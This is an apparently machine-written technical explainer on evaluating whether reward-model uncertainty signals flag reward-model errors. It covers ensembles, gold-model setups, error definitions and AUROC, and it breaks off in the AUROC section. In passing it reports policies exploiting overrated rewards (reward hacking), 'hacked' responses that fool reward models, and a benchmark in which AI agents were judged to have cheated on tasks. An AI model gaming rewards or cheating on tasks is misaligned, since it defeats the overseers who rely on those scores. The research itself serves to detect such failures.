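# How to test whether reward-model uncertainty detects reward-model errors

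## What reward-model uncertainty is and what a test of it must settle

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People can compare some tens of thousands of responses, but training a language model on such judgements takes far more, so developers train a reward model on those comparisons and use its scores for everything else. Some of those scores are wrong, so researchers have proposed attaching an uncertainty signal to each one, a second number that is meant to be higher where the score is less reliable. Researchers have to test whether it is, and the result depends a good deal on how they run the test.

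### From comparisons to scores

For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They built the reward model by adding a final linear layer to a language model that could already write summaries. The layer outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for post $x$ and summary $y$.

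The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these scores to people's choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the summary the labeller chose and $y^-$ is the other one. The loss on a comparison is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen summary three points higher than the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points lower.

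The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a single score means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself (the policy) so that its responses score higher. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

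$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the price of moving away from that start. They included the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model had seen in training.

Both procedures search for high scores, which turns up overrated responses along with good ones. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early version of their reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. This problem, called overoptimisation, is the main reason for wanting an uncertainty signal. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual remedy as the average score of several reward models minus $\gamma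 U$, where $U$ is the uncertainty and $\gamma$ is a weight. The subtraction helps if $U$ is high where the score is too high. If $U$ is high elsewhere, the subtraction drives the policy away from good responses without lowering the scores of overrated ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes the helpful case, in which some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. A test has to check whether this assumption holds.

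### Noise in the preferences and gaps in the data

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce.

The Reddit comparisons contain plenty of aleatoric uncertainty. Stiennon and colleagues found that members of their own research team picked the same summary 73% of the time. When careful judges are split on a pair, a probability near one half is correct, and collecting more comparisons would not change it. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, add that one person's preferences shift with mood and context.

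Summaries that copied sentences from the source did poorly with labellers on Reddit posts, but on news articles, labellers in the same project preferred the article's opening sentences to the dataset's reference summaries. A reward model trained only on Reddit comparisons has no evidence of this reversal. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic because some comparisons on news articles would provide that evidence.

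A standard identity, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to preference data, splits the variance of the label $Y$ (1 if the person prefers $y$, 0 otherwise) into these two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the reward models that fit the training data. Take two such models. If both give a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the variance still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now disagreement between the models and only 0.09 is noise. The average probability is identical in the two cases. Gleave and Irving suspect that this mattered in their summarisation data, where the noise varied widely from pair to pair and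 was often large enough to drown out the epistemic part.

Papers differ on where they put the noise, so "variance" can mean different things. *RewardUQ* treats the true score as fixed and assigns all randomness to the person's choice, so any uncertainty about a score is epistemic. Lou and colleagues treat the score itself as random. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) accordingly classes a variance predicted by the reward model as aleatoric, and a spread over possible network weights as epistemic.

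### The main signals

**Ensemble disagreement** is the most common signal. One trains $K$ reward models that differ in random seed or in their sample of the data, and takes the standard deviation of their scores:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

The ensemble's members should agree where the training data determined their scores and disagree elsewhere. But their scores can also differ for other reasons. The training loss ignores additive constants, so one member may score every response ten points higher than another. The standard deviation of those two scores is then about seven on every response, and real disagreement is hard to see. *RewardUQ* counters this with a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Gleave and Irving avoid it by taking the variance of the members' preference probabilities for a pair of responses, since the constants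 cancel when two scores from the same member are compared.

Chance also contributes to the measured variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error of a variance estimated from five ensemble members at about 71%. The same formula gives 100% for three members.

An ensemble can also miss errors because its members may all be wrong in the same direction. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every member from a single pre-trained language model, and the rank correlation between ensemble variance and error never rose above 0.36, even with 42 members. They attribute this weak correlation to limited diversity among the members.

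**Last-layer distance** needs only one reward model. Let $e$ be the response's embedding, the vector that the network computes just before its final linear layer. Zhang and colleagues use

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over every response in the preference data, chosen or rejected, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible. Suppose a thousand training embeddings of length one all point along the same axis, and $\lambda = 1$. A new unit-length embedding on that axis gets $u \approx 0.03$, and one at right angles to it gets $u = 1$.

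$M$ does not depend on the preference labels. If every label in the training set were flipped and the embeddings held fixed, the refitted reward model would reverse its rankings but keep exactly the same uncertainties. The uncertainty therefore measures unfamiliarity by construction, and its link to error has to come from theory. Under assumptions that include an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues show that with high probability the error is at most $b\,u(x,y)$ plus a constant, where $b$ depends on the preference data and the confidence level. They drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a score can be accurate far from the training data, and it can be wrong by up to the constant even where $u$ is close to zero. The uncertainty also grows with the length of the embedding $e$.

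**A variance head** makes uncertainty an output of the network. The reward model of Lou and colleagues predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a log standard deviation $s_i$ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and they take the total variance:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \exp(2 s_i).$$

The predicted variance reflects scatter in the ratings, as Lou and colleagues intend. On an input unlike the training data, though, the model extrapolates the variance just as it does the mean, and there is no obvious reason to trust the variance more. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they use an ensemble of three such models and take the largest gap between any two.

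**The margin** costs nothing, because any reward model already provides it:

$$u(x,y,y') = -\,|r(x,y) - r(x,y')|.$$

A small margin between two responses' scores means that the Bradley-Terry probability of one being preferred to the other is near one half. But even a perfect reward model would give a small margin to two equally good summaries, and a confidently mistaken one gives a large margin to a pair it ranks in the wrong order. The margin is defined only for pairs, which limits its use in reinforcement learning, where each response gets its own score.

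### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Applying the Reddit reward model to news gives it a kind of text that its preference data did not include. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, all of the human data came from Reddit, although the underlying language models had seen news articles in pre-training.

A reward model's scores can be as accurate on news comparisons as on Reddit comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, and labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. Gleave and Irving trained their own reward models on the same data and tested them on both sources. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters matched the human label on 64.8% of Reddit comparisons and 65.9% of news comparisons. Only their smallest model did worse on news (58.7%, against 60.7%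 on Reddit), and that gap is within the margins of error.

Imagine a detector that recognises news perfectly and flags all of it. Give it a thousand Reddit comparisons and a thousand news comparisons, with the larger model's error rates. There are about 693 errors in all, 341 of them on news, so the detector flags 49% of the errors. It also flags 50% of the correct judgements. Its recognition of the new dataset is flawless and it is useless for finding mistakes. (Many of these "errors" are also pairs on which people disagree among themselves, so the true error rates are lower and less certain than the raw figures.)

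The same project also provides the opposite case, in which the reward model makes errors on inputs that look ordinary. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits, which kept the text close to an ordinary summary. When the edits made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. The reward model is biased towards longer summaries.

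Crossing the two properties gives four cases:

| | Score is right | Score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Uncertainty should be low. Example: an original summary against a copy with the participants' roles swapped, which the reward model gets right 97.2% of the time. | Uncertainty should be high, although nothing about the input is new. Example: an improvement that shortens the summary. |
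| **Unfamiliar input** | Uncertainty should be low, despite the new source. Example: most of the news comparisons. | Uncertainty should be high. Example: a news summary misjudged because the preference data held only Reddit posts. |

A detector that responds only to unfamiliar text is right when the reward model scores familiar text correctly or unfamiliar text incorrectly, and wrong in the other two cases. If the test set contains only the first two cases, such as ordinary Reddit summaries that the model ranks correctly and strange text on which it fails, this detector will perform as well as one that recognises errors. To distinguish them, a test must compare correct and incorrect scores within familiar text or within unfamiliar text.

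Which row matters depends on what the signal is for. A general error detector has to work in both. An epistemic signal only has to work in the bottom row, where it must distinguish extrapolation errors from the many unfamiliar inputs that the reward model handles well. An ensemble therefore shouldn't fail the test for missing a length bias that every member learned from the same comparisons, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to catch that bias either.

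The same confusion arose earlier in research on image classifiers and other networks. A common test, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes, measures how well uncertainty separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't, without checking whether the network's predictions are correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) instead defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and the ideal monitor as one that flags every input outside that scope. Two reward models trained on the same data can have different scopes and so need different monitors, even though the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

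### The choices in every protocol

Anyone testing an uncertainty signal must choose the signal, a definition of error, the test inputs, the metric, and the simpler predictors that the signal must beat. Published protocols differ considerably in these choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), for instance, ranks test samples by uncertainty and measures prediction error on the least uncertain half.

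| | Signal | Error | Test inputs | Metric | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Variance of ensemble probabilities | Divergence from the probabilities of a reward model with more training data | Held-out Reddit and news comparisons | Rank correlation | Ensembles of other sizes |
| *RewardUQ* | Confidence interval around each score | Rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one | RewardBench, a public benchmark | A ranking score and calibration errors | Four uncertainty methods with one another |
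| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | Uncertainty from a reward model that predicts quantiles | Distance from the annotated score | Three public preference datasets | Error on the least uncertain half | Fourteen other uncertainty methods |

These choices interact. When human labels define the truth, some of what counts as error is human disagreement, so a signal can do well by detecting noise. Gleave and Irving avoid this by using another reward model to define the truth, which later work calls a gold reward model. A metric computed on the least uncertain half of the examples depends on the reward model's accuracy as well as on the signal, because a better reward model has smaller errors there even if the uncertainty ranking is random. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and counts the true and false predictions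 in the confident and unconfident groups. Those counts show whether confident predictions are correct more often, but not whether the input was familiar, so a good result on a benchmark with mixed sources could still come from recognising the source.

Every entry in the last column of the table is another uncertainty method or another version of the same one. Beating these is informative, but there are also cruder baselines, such as the margin, the dataset name and the response length. On the shortening edits, every reward-model error consists of scoring the longer summary higher, so a rule that flags every case where the longer summary scores higher would catch all of those errors without training a second model.

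## Deciding what counts as a reward-model error

To test an uncertainty signal, you need a list of the reward model's mistakes, and to make that list you need to know the right scores. Getting them from people is expensive. Estimating what share of people prefer one summary to another, to within ten percentage points, takes about a hundred votes on that pair alone. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation avoid this expense by using a synthetic setting, where a second reward model replaces people.

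### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the setup that later studies copy. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where it had learned from human comparisons. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and Gao and colleagues marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure the proxies' loss. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance.)

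The proxy learns only which response won, as it would from human labellers. The experimenters also have the gold model, so they can score any new response with both models and compare the results.

These labels discard the strength of the gold model's preference. Pairs that it separates by 0.1 points and by 5 points get the same kind of label, and in both cases the proxy can lower its training loss by widening its own margin. The proxy's scores therefore end up on a different scale from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues corrected for this after the experiments. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's responses averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that minimised its cross-entropy loss against the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. If the gold model typically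 separates two responses by 0.5 points (a probability of 0.62) and the proxy separates them by 3 points (a probability of 0.95), the multiplier should be about one sixth. None of these steps changes which response wins best-of-n sampling.

### Why raw score gaps mean little

Subtracting one average per model doesn't correct for offsets that may differ from prompt to prompt. Each training comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt leaves the training loss unchanged (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*).

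A proxy could score every answer to a cooking question two points too high and every answer to a coding question two points too low, yet still rank the answers to each question correctly. With equal numbers of cooking and coding answers, its average score would also be correct. A tester who counted raw gaps from the gold score would call every score an error, but best-of-n sampling would be unaffected, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

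Eisenstein and colleagues use the same kind of training term as *RewardUQ* to pull scores towards zero. This leaves less room for an arbitrary constant in the scores, but the constant may still differ between the proxy and the gold model. A more direct remedy is to score several responses to each prompt and subtract each model's average for that prompt. This preserves the score differences that affect which response wins.

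Scaling the gold scores to a standard deviation of one makes gaps easy to report, because a gap of one then means one gold standard deviation. But the Bradley-Terry formula no longer gives the right probabilities when applied to the scaled scores. If the original standard deviation was two points, a normalised margin of 1 stands for two original points and a probability of 0.88, but applying the formula to the normalised margin gives 0.73. Testers who need preference probabilities should compute them from the original gold scores.

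### Four definitions of error

Let $g$ be the gold score of a response and $s$ the proxy's score, both centred by prompt and on the same scale. Write $g'$ and $s'$ for the scores of another response to the same prompt, and let $q = \sigma(g-g')$ and $p = \sigma(s-s')$ be the two models' preference probabilities. Studies use at least four definitions of error:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{absolute gap:}\quad & |s-g| \\
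\text{signed overstatement:}\quad & s-g \\
\text{wrong order:}\quad & (s-s')(g-g') < 0 \\
\text{divergence:}\quad & q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}
\end{aligned}$$

The two gaps apply to single responses, which suits reinforcement learning, where each response gets its own reward. Wrong order and divergence apply to pairs of responses and need no centring, because any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels within a pair. The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the gold model's probabilities to the proxy's. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as the proxy puts less probability on the response the gold model prefers.

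Wrong order and divergence can disagree badly about which pairs are the problem:

| Gold margin | Proxy margin | Gold probability | Proxy probability | Wrong order? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | Yes | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.550 | No | 0.42 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | Yes | 1.52 |

The top row is a near-tie. The gold model estimates that a person would choose the "better" response only 52.5% of the time, so the proxy's 47.5% is off by just 5 percentage points. Wrong order still counts this as a full error, the same as the confident reversal in the bottom row. It counts the middle row as a success, even though the proxy gives roughly even odds to a nearly certain preference and its divergence is about 80 times that of the near-tie.

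### Near-ties

Near-ties produce many wrong-order errors. Suppose the proxy's margins differ from the gold margins by a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The proxy then reverses 31% of the pairs with a gold margin of 0.1 but fewer than one in a million of the pairs with a gold margin of 1, even though its margin estimates are equally accurate in both groups.

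In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give an idea of how common close pairs are. They repeated Gao's setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat platform and formed 300,000 pairs. In one version they always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. In another they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels came out differently. The expected rate would be the same if every pair had a gold margin of about 0.68.

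Random labels of this kind are reasonable for training a proxy, since human labels are noisy too, but they are a poor way to decide what the proxy got wrong, because an exact copy of the gold model would be marked wrong on a third of the pairs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) instead mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate human annotators, who agree on 60% to 75% of comparisons. If they chose those pairs at random, they mislabelled clear pairs as often as close ones, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula mislabels mostly close pairs. With either method, the experimenters still have the clean gold scores and should use those for the test.

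An uncertainty signal can predict wrong-order errors well just by finding close pairs. The proxy's own margin does this with no extra computation. Ensemble variance partly does it too when computed on probabilities, because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero. The same small spread in the members' margins produces a spread in probability about 5.5 times as large near a margin of zero as near a margin of three. A test on wrong-order errors can therefore give a high score to an ensemble even if its members' disagreement carries no information about gaps in the data.

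Testers can discard pairs whose gold margin is below some threshold, and report results at several thresholds to show how much the choice matters. They can also build pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality. *HARVE* (2026) pairs a good response to each prompt with a "hacked" one, and counts a reward model as right only if it scores the good one higher, so ties count as failures. Eight open reward models chose the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one of them chose it only 21% of the time on an attack called hedge stripping. Random errors on near-ties would give a rate of about 50%, so this model systematically preferred the wrong response.

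### Overstatement and understatement

Ensemble disagreement, last-layer distance and predicted variance are never negative, so they cannot show whether a score is too high or too low. The direction of the error matters under optimisation because best-of-n sampling tends to pick an overrated bad response, while an underrated good response just goes unused.

An unsigned signal is perfect if it equals the absolute gap between the proxy score and the gold score for every response. But if the proxy overstates as often as it understates, and the tester counts only overstatements of more than one point as errors, half of the responses with a perfect signal above one will be false alarms. Subtracting the signal from the proxy score, the usual remedy, brings each overrated response to exactly its gold score but leaves each underrated response twice as far below its gold score as before.

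The proxy's score can itself predict overstatement. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. When both are normal with mean zero, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, a response that the proxy scores at 3 has an expected gold score of 2.4. A response at −3 has an expected gold score of −2.4, so the proxy underrates it on average. A test of a signal against signed error should therefore check whether the signal predicts that error better than the raw proxy score does. Rescaling the proxy against the gold model's probabilities, as Gao and colleagues did, removes most of this pattern in this simple case. Rescaling cannot remove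 errors that appear only on responses unlike those in the validation set.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that a process reward model's scores were too high on average, both on data like its training set and on a geometry dataset left out of training. A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

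The right score also depends on which language model finishes the solution. Suppose the process reward model gives a partial solution 0.7. The language model that generated the reward model's training data succeeds 60% of the time from there, and the one now in use succeeds 40% of the time. The score overstates the current language model's chance of success by 0.3. The reward model accounts for only 0.1 of that, and the change of language model accounts for the other 0.2. The paper presents the overstatement it measured as evidence of such a change, so the reward model may account for only part of it.

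A test of uncertainty about the reward model should use the 0.1, which means finishing the solutions with the original language model. A separate experiment in the same paper did so. The original language model finished each partial solution 16 times, and a second language model compared the results with the known answer. (With 16 attempts, the measured success rate has a standard error of up to 0.125, so some of the error on any single solution is just chance.)

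### Gleave and Irving's oracle

Gleave and Irving, for example, first tested uncertainty indirectly, by using it for active learning, in which an algorithm picks which comparisons people should label. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should identify the informative comparisons. They built ensembles by copying a pre-trained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuning the whole network. For each member, they also randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so that each trained on a different half of the data.

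Their algorithm looked at 16 Reddit comparisons at a time and selected one to label, until it had selected 4,096. They tried three selection methods, which chose the comparison with the highest ensemble variance, the one whose predicted probability was closest to one half, or the one that a randomly picked ensemble member scored highest. Over five training runs, none of these methods did significantly better than random selection on either the Reddit test set or the news comparisons.

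The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them to choose comparisons, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To separate these causes, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gives a pair a probability of 0.6, an ensemble that predicts 0.6 has made no error, even though the individual label is hard to predict.

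One study measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities. It then ranked pairs by uncertainty and by error and computed the Spearman correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched and 0 if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variance in the ranks. Yet the ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated. Larger models did modestly better. Giving the members different halves of the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

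Gleave and Irving blame the members' shared pre-trained starting point. They also suggest, extrapolating from the rise in correlation with ensemble size, that thousands of members might be enough, but there is reason to doubt this. By the formula of Hahami and colleagues, the chance error in an estimated variance falls from about 100% with 3 members to about 22% with 42. Most of the chance error was therefore gone by the time the correlation reached 0.36, and adding more members of the same kind can't remove much more.

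Even the correlation of 0.36 may slightly overstate how well the ensemble's uncertainty tracks its errors. For small errors, both the variance of the probabilities and the KL divergence shrink as the predicted probability moves away from one half. This shared trend produces some correlation even if the spread in the members' margins is unrelated to their errors. The effect is probably modest on these data because few preferences are lopsided. Testers could check by repeating the calculation with the variance of the margins.

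*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that uncertainty bounds the reward's error. That could be true even if uncertainty and error are only weakly correlated, because the bound could be very loose. But such a loose bound is of little use for deciding which scores to lower.

Gleave and Irving also computed these correlations on the 2,284 news comparisons, which they used as an out-of-distribution test set. The oracle is less reliable there because it, like the reward model, presumably learned from Reddit, so its probabilities for news are extrapolations. The measured error on news is therefore the difference between two extrapolations, one from more data than the other.

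### Human votes and checkable answers

One solution is to check the reward model against new human judgments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark half made up of fresh human votes. That half contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues exclude tie votes when they compute accuracy, which removes some near-ties but not those where the user picked an answer anyway.

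The most accurate reward model listed, Athene-RM-70B, agrees with 66.6% of the Arena votes. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't tell whether a disagreement is the reward model's error or one user's unusual taste, and we can't conclude that a third of the model's judgements are wrong. If the votes were as noisy as the labels that Aouad and colleagues sampled from their gold model, a flawless reward model would also agree with about 66% of them.

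The other half of the benchmark uses answers that a program can check. It draws on existing test sets of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, code and instruction following. Four language models each answered a prompt 32 times, and Frick and colleagues ran the original test's checker on every answer. They dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, which left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers. An error is a pair in which the reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one.

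This definition avoids several of the earlier problems. The correct label does not come from another reward model, and the two answers are not nearly tied, because one is right and the other is wrong. Both answers come from the same language model and respond to the same prompt, so recognising the source of the text does not help a reward model choose between them. The wrong answers are also the language model's natural mistakes, whereas many benchmarks create bad responses by damaging good ones.

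Simple cues can do well. On the coding test, a baseline based on verbosity picks the correct answer only 31% of the time. Reversing its choices would give about 69%, better than all but one of the nine trained reward models in the comparison.

Checkable tasks cover only a small part of what people want from a response. A checker doesn't measure which of two correct answers is clearer or kinder. Frick and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of nine reward models and collecting 12,190 human votes on the results. The language model tuned with InternLM2-20B was rated 1173, no better than the untuned model's 1178. The one tuned with the smaller InternLM2-7B was rated 1204, even though InternLM2-20B had been slightly more accurate on the checkable answers, at 63% against 60%.

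Across the nine reward models, accuracy on human votes predicted the final ratings better than accuracy on checkable answers did. Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings, but with only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The comparison suggests that correctness and human preference differ, but not by how much.

Some studies instead compare whole policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adds a non-synthetic experiment that trains a reward model on a public preference dataset and rates training checkpoints by how often each beats the others. Such comparisons can show that a policy got worse, which is a useful check on the synthetic results. However, they do not identify which scores were wrong, and testing an uncertainty signal requires a list of those errors.

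### How much depends on the gold model

The synthetic setup is still the only one of these that gives an exact, noise-free score for any response to any prompt. But that score comes from the gold model, and the proxy may share the gold model's mistakes. All the reward models in the experiments of Gao and colleagues have the GPT-3 architecture and started from GPT-3 models. If pre-training leads both the gold model and the proxy to overrate confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the measured error on those answers is zero. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. They add that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

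Eisenstein and colleagues provide the best evidence that shared pre-training matters. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times. For each task and model size, this gave 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. They then took the response that one reward model scored highest in a set and scored it with the others. Reward models from the same pre-training run as the first gave these responses higher scores than reward models from other runs did. The gap did not disappear with larger models.

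A gold model that shares its pre-training with the proxy is likely to miss some of the proxy's overstatements. This makes the proxy look more accurate than it is. It also makes a signal that correctly flags those overstatements look worse, because the correct flags are counted as false alarms. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reward models with a larger one trained on the same preference data. They worried that its errors might correlate with those of the smaller models, so they added a judge from a different model family that had not been trained on that data.

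Aouad and colleagues combine a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, which should reduce the overlap. But a separately pre-trained gold model still has to extrapolate. It was trained on human comparisons of particular kinds of text, so its score for a bizarre response from a heavily optimised policy is also unreliable. An uncertainty signal matters most on such responses. Using a larger gold model offers limited reassurance, since it doesn't fill the gaps in narrow training data.

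Studies that use the same gold model also share any errors it makes. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same one. Agreement between these two studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different gold models.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train language models on scores from a weaker judge, which checks each response against a list of criteria, and use a stronger judge from another company as the gold standard. They say that the gold judge is not ground truth, so they interpret changes in the gap between the two judges' scores rather than its size. In one run, the gold score peaked at about 31% and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. A fixed bias in either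 judge could not produce that pattern, but they acknowledge that it could arise if the gold judge's errors changed along with the policy.

This argument applies only partly to tests of uncertainty signals. Centring the scores removes a fixed bias but not one that affects some kinds of response more than others, and that remaining bias will make the test count the wrong responses as errors.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives a rough sense of how much the choice of judge can change such a list, although it tests language-model judges, not gold reward models. The judges decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. On one kind of task, a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 59 of 60 runs by the same agent, nearly all of which they called cheating. On a more ambiguous kind, they agreed on 51 of 60 runs, but the Claude judge found cheating in 25.0% and the GPT judge in 36.7%, which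 made the GPT judge's list almost 50% longer.

No study of reward-model uncertainty appears to have repeated its test with a different gold reward model. Rescoring the test responses with a new gold model would not be enough, because the old one also labelled the proxy's training data. Some of the proxy's errors would come from what it failed to learn, and others from what it learned from the old gold model's labels. More preference data labelled by the old gold model would reduce only the first kind. Testers would have to relabel the training comparisons with each gold model, retrain every ensemble member and compare the uncertainty signals again. This is feasible with the small proxies that these studies use, and a signal that ranks first under one gold model and third under another has not been shown to detect errors in general.

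## Scoring the signal with AUROC and related ranking measures

After computing the gold scores, a tester has two numbers for each case, the size of the proxy's error and the value of the uncertainty signal. These numbers are on unrelated scales. An ensemble's standard deviation might run from 0 to 2 and a last-layer distance from 0 to 40, so testers usually check only whether the signal ranks errors above correct cases. The standard measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

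### AUROC on eight cases

Take eight responses, and call the proxy's score an error if it is more than one point away from the gold score.

| Case | Uncertainty | Gap from gold score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0.7 | 1.1 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| E | 0.4 | 2.4 | Yes |
| F | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| G | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| H | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

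AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_e n_c}\sum_{i \in \text{errors}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{correct}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big),$$

where $n_e$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of errors and correct cases. Three errors and five correct cases make 15 pairs. A is more uncertain than all five correct cases, which adds 5. C is more uncertain than all of them except B, which adds 4. E loses to B and D, ties with F and beats G and H, which adds 2.5. The total is 11.5 out of 15, or 0.77. A useless signal would get about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

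AUROC is named for the area under a curve, which equals the probability described above. A case is flagged if its uncertainty is above a threshold. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct cases flagged as the threshold falls.

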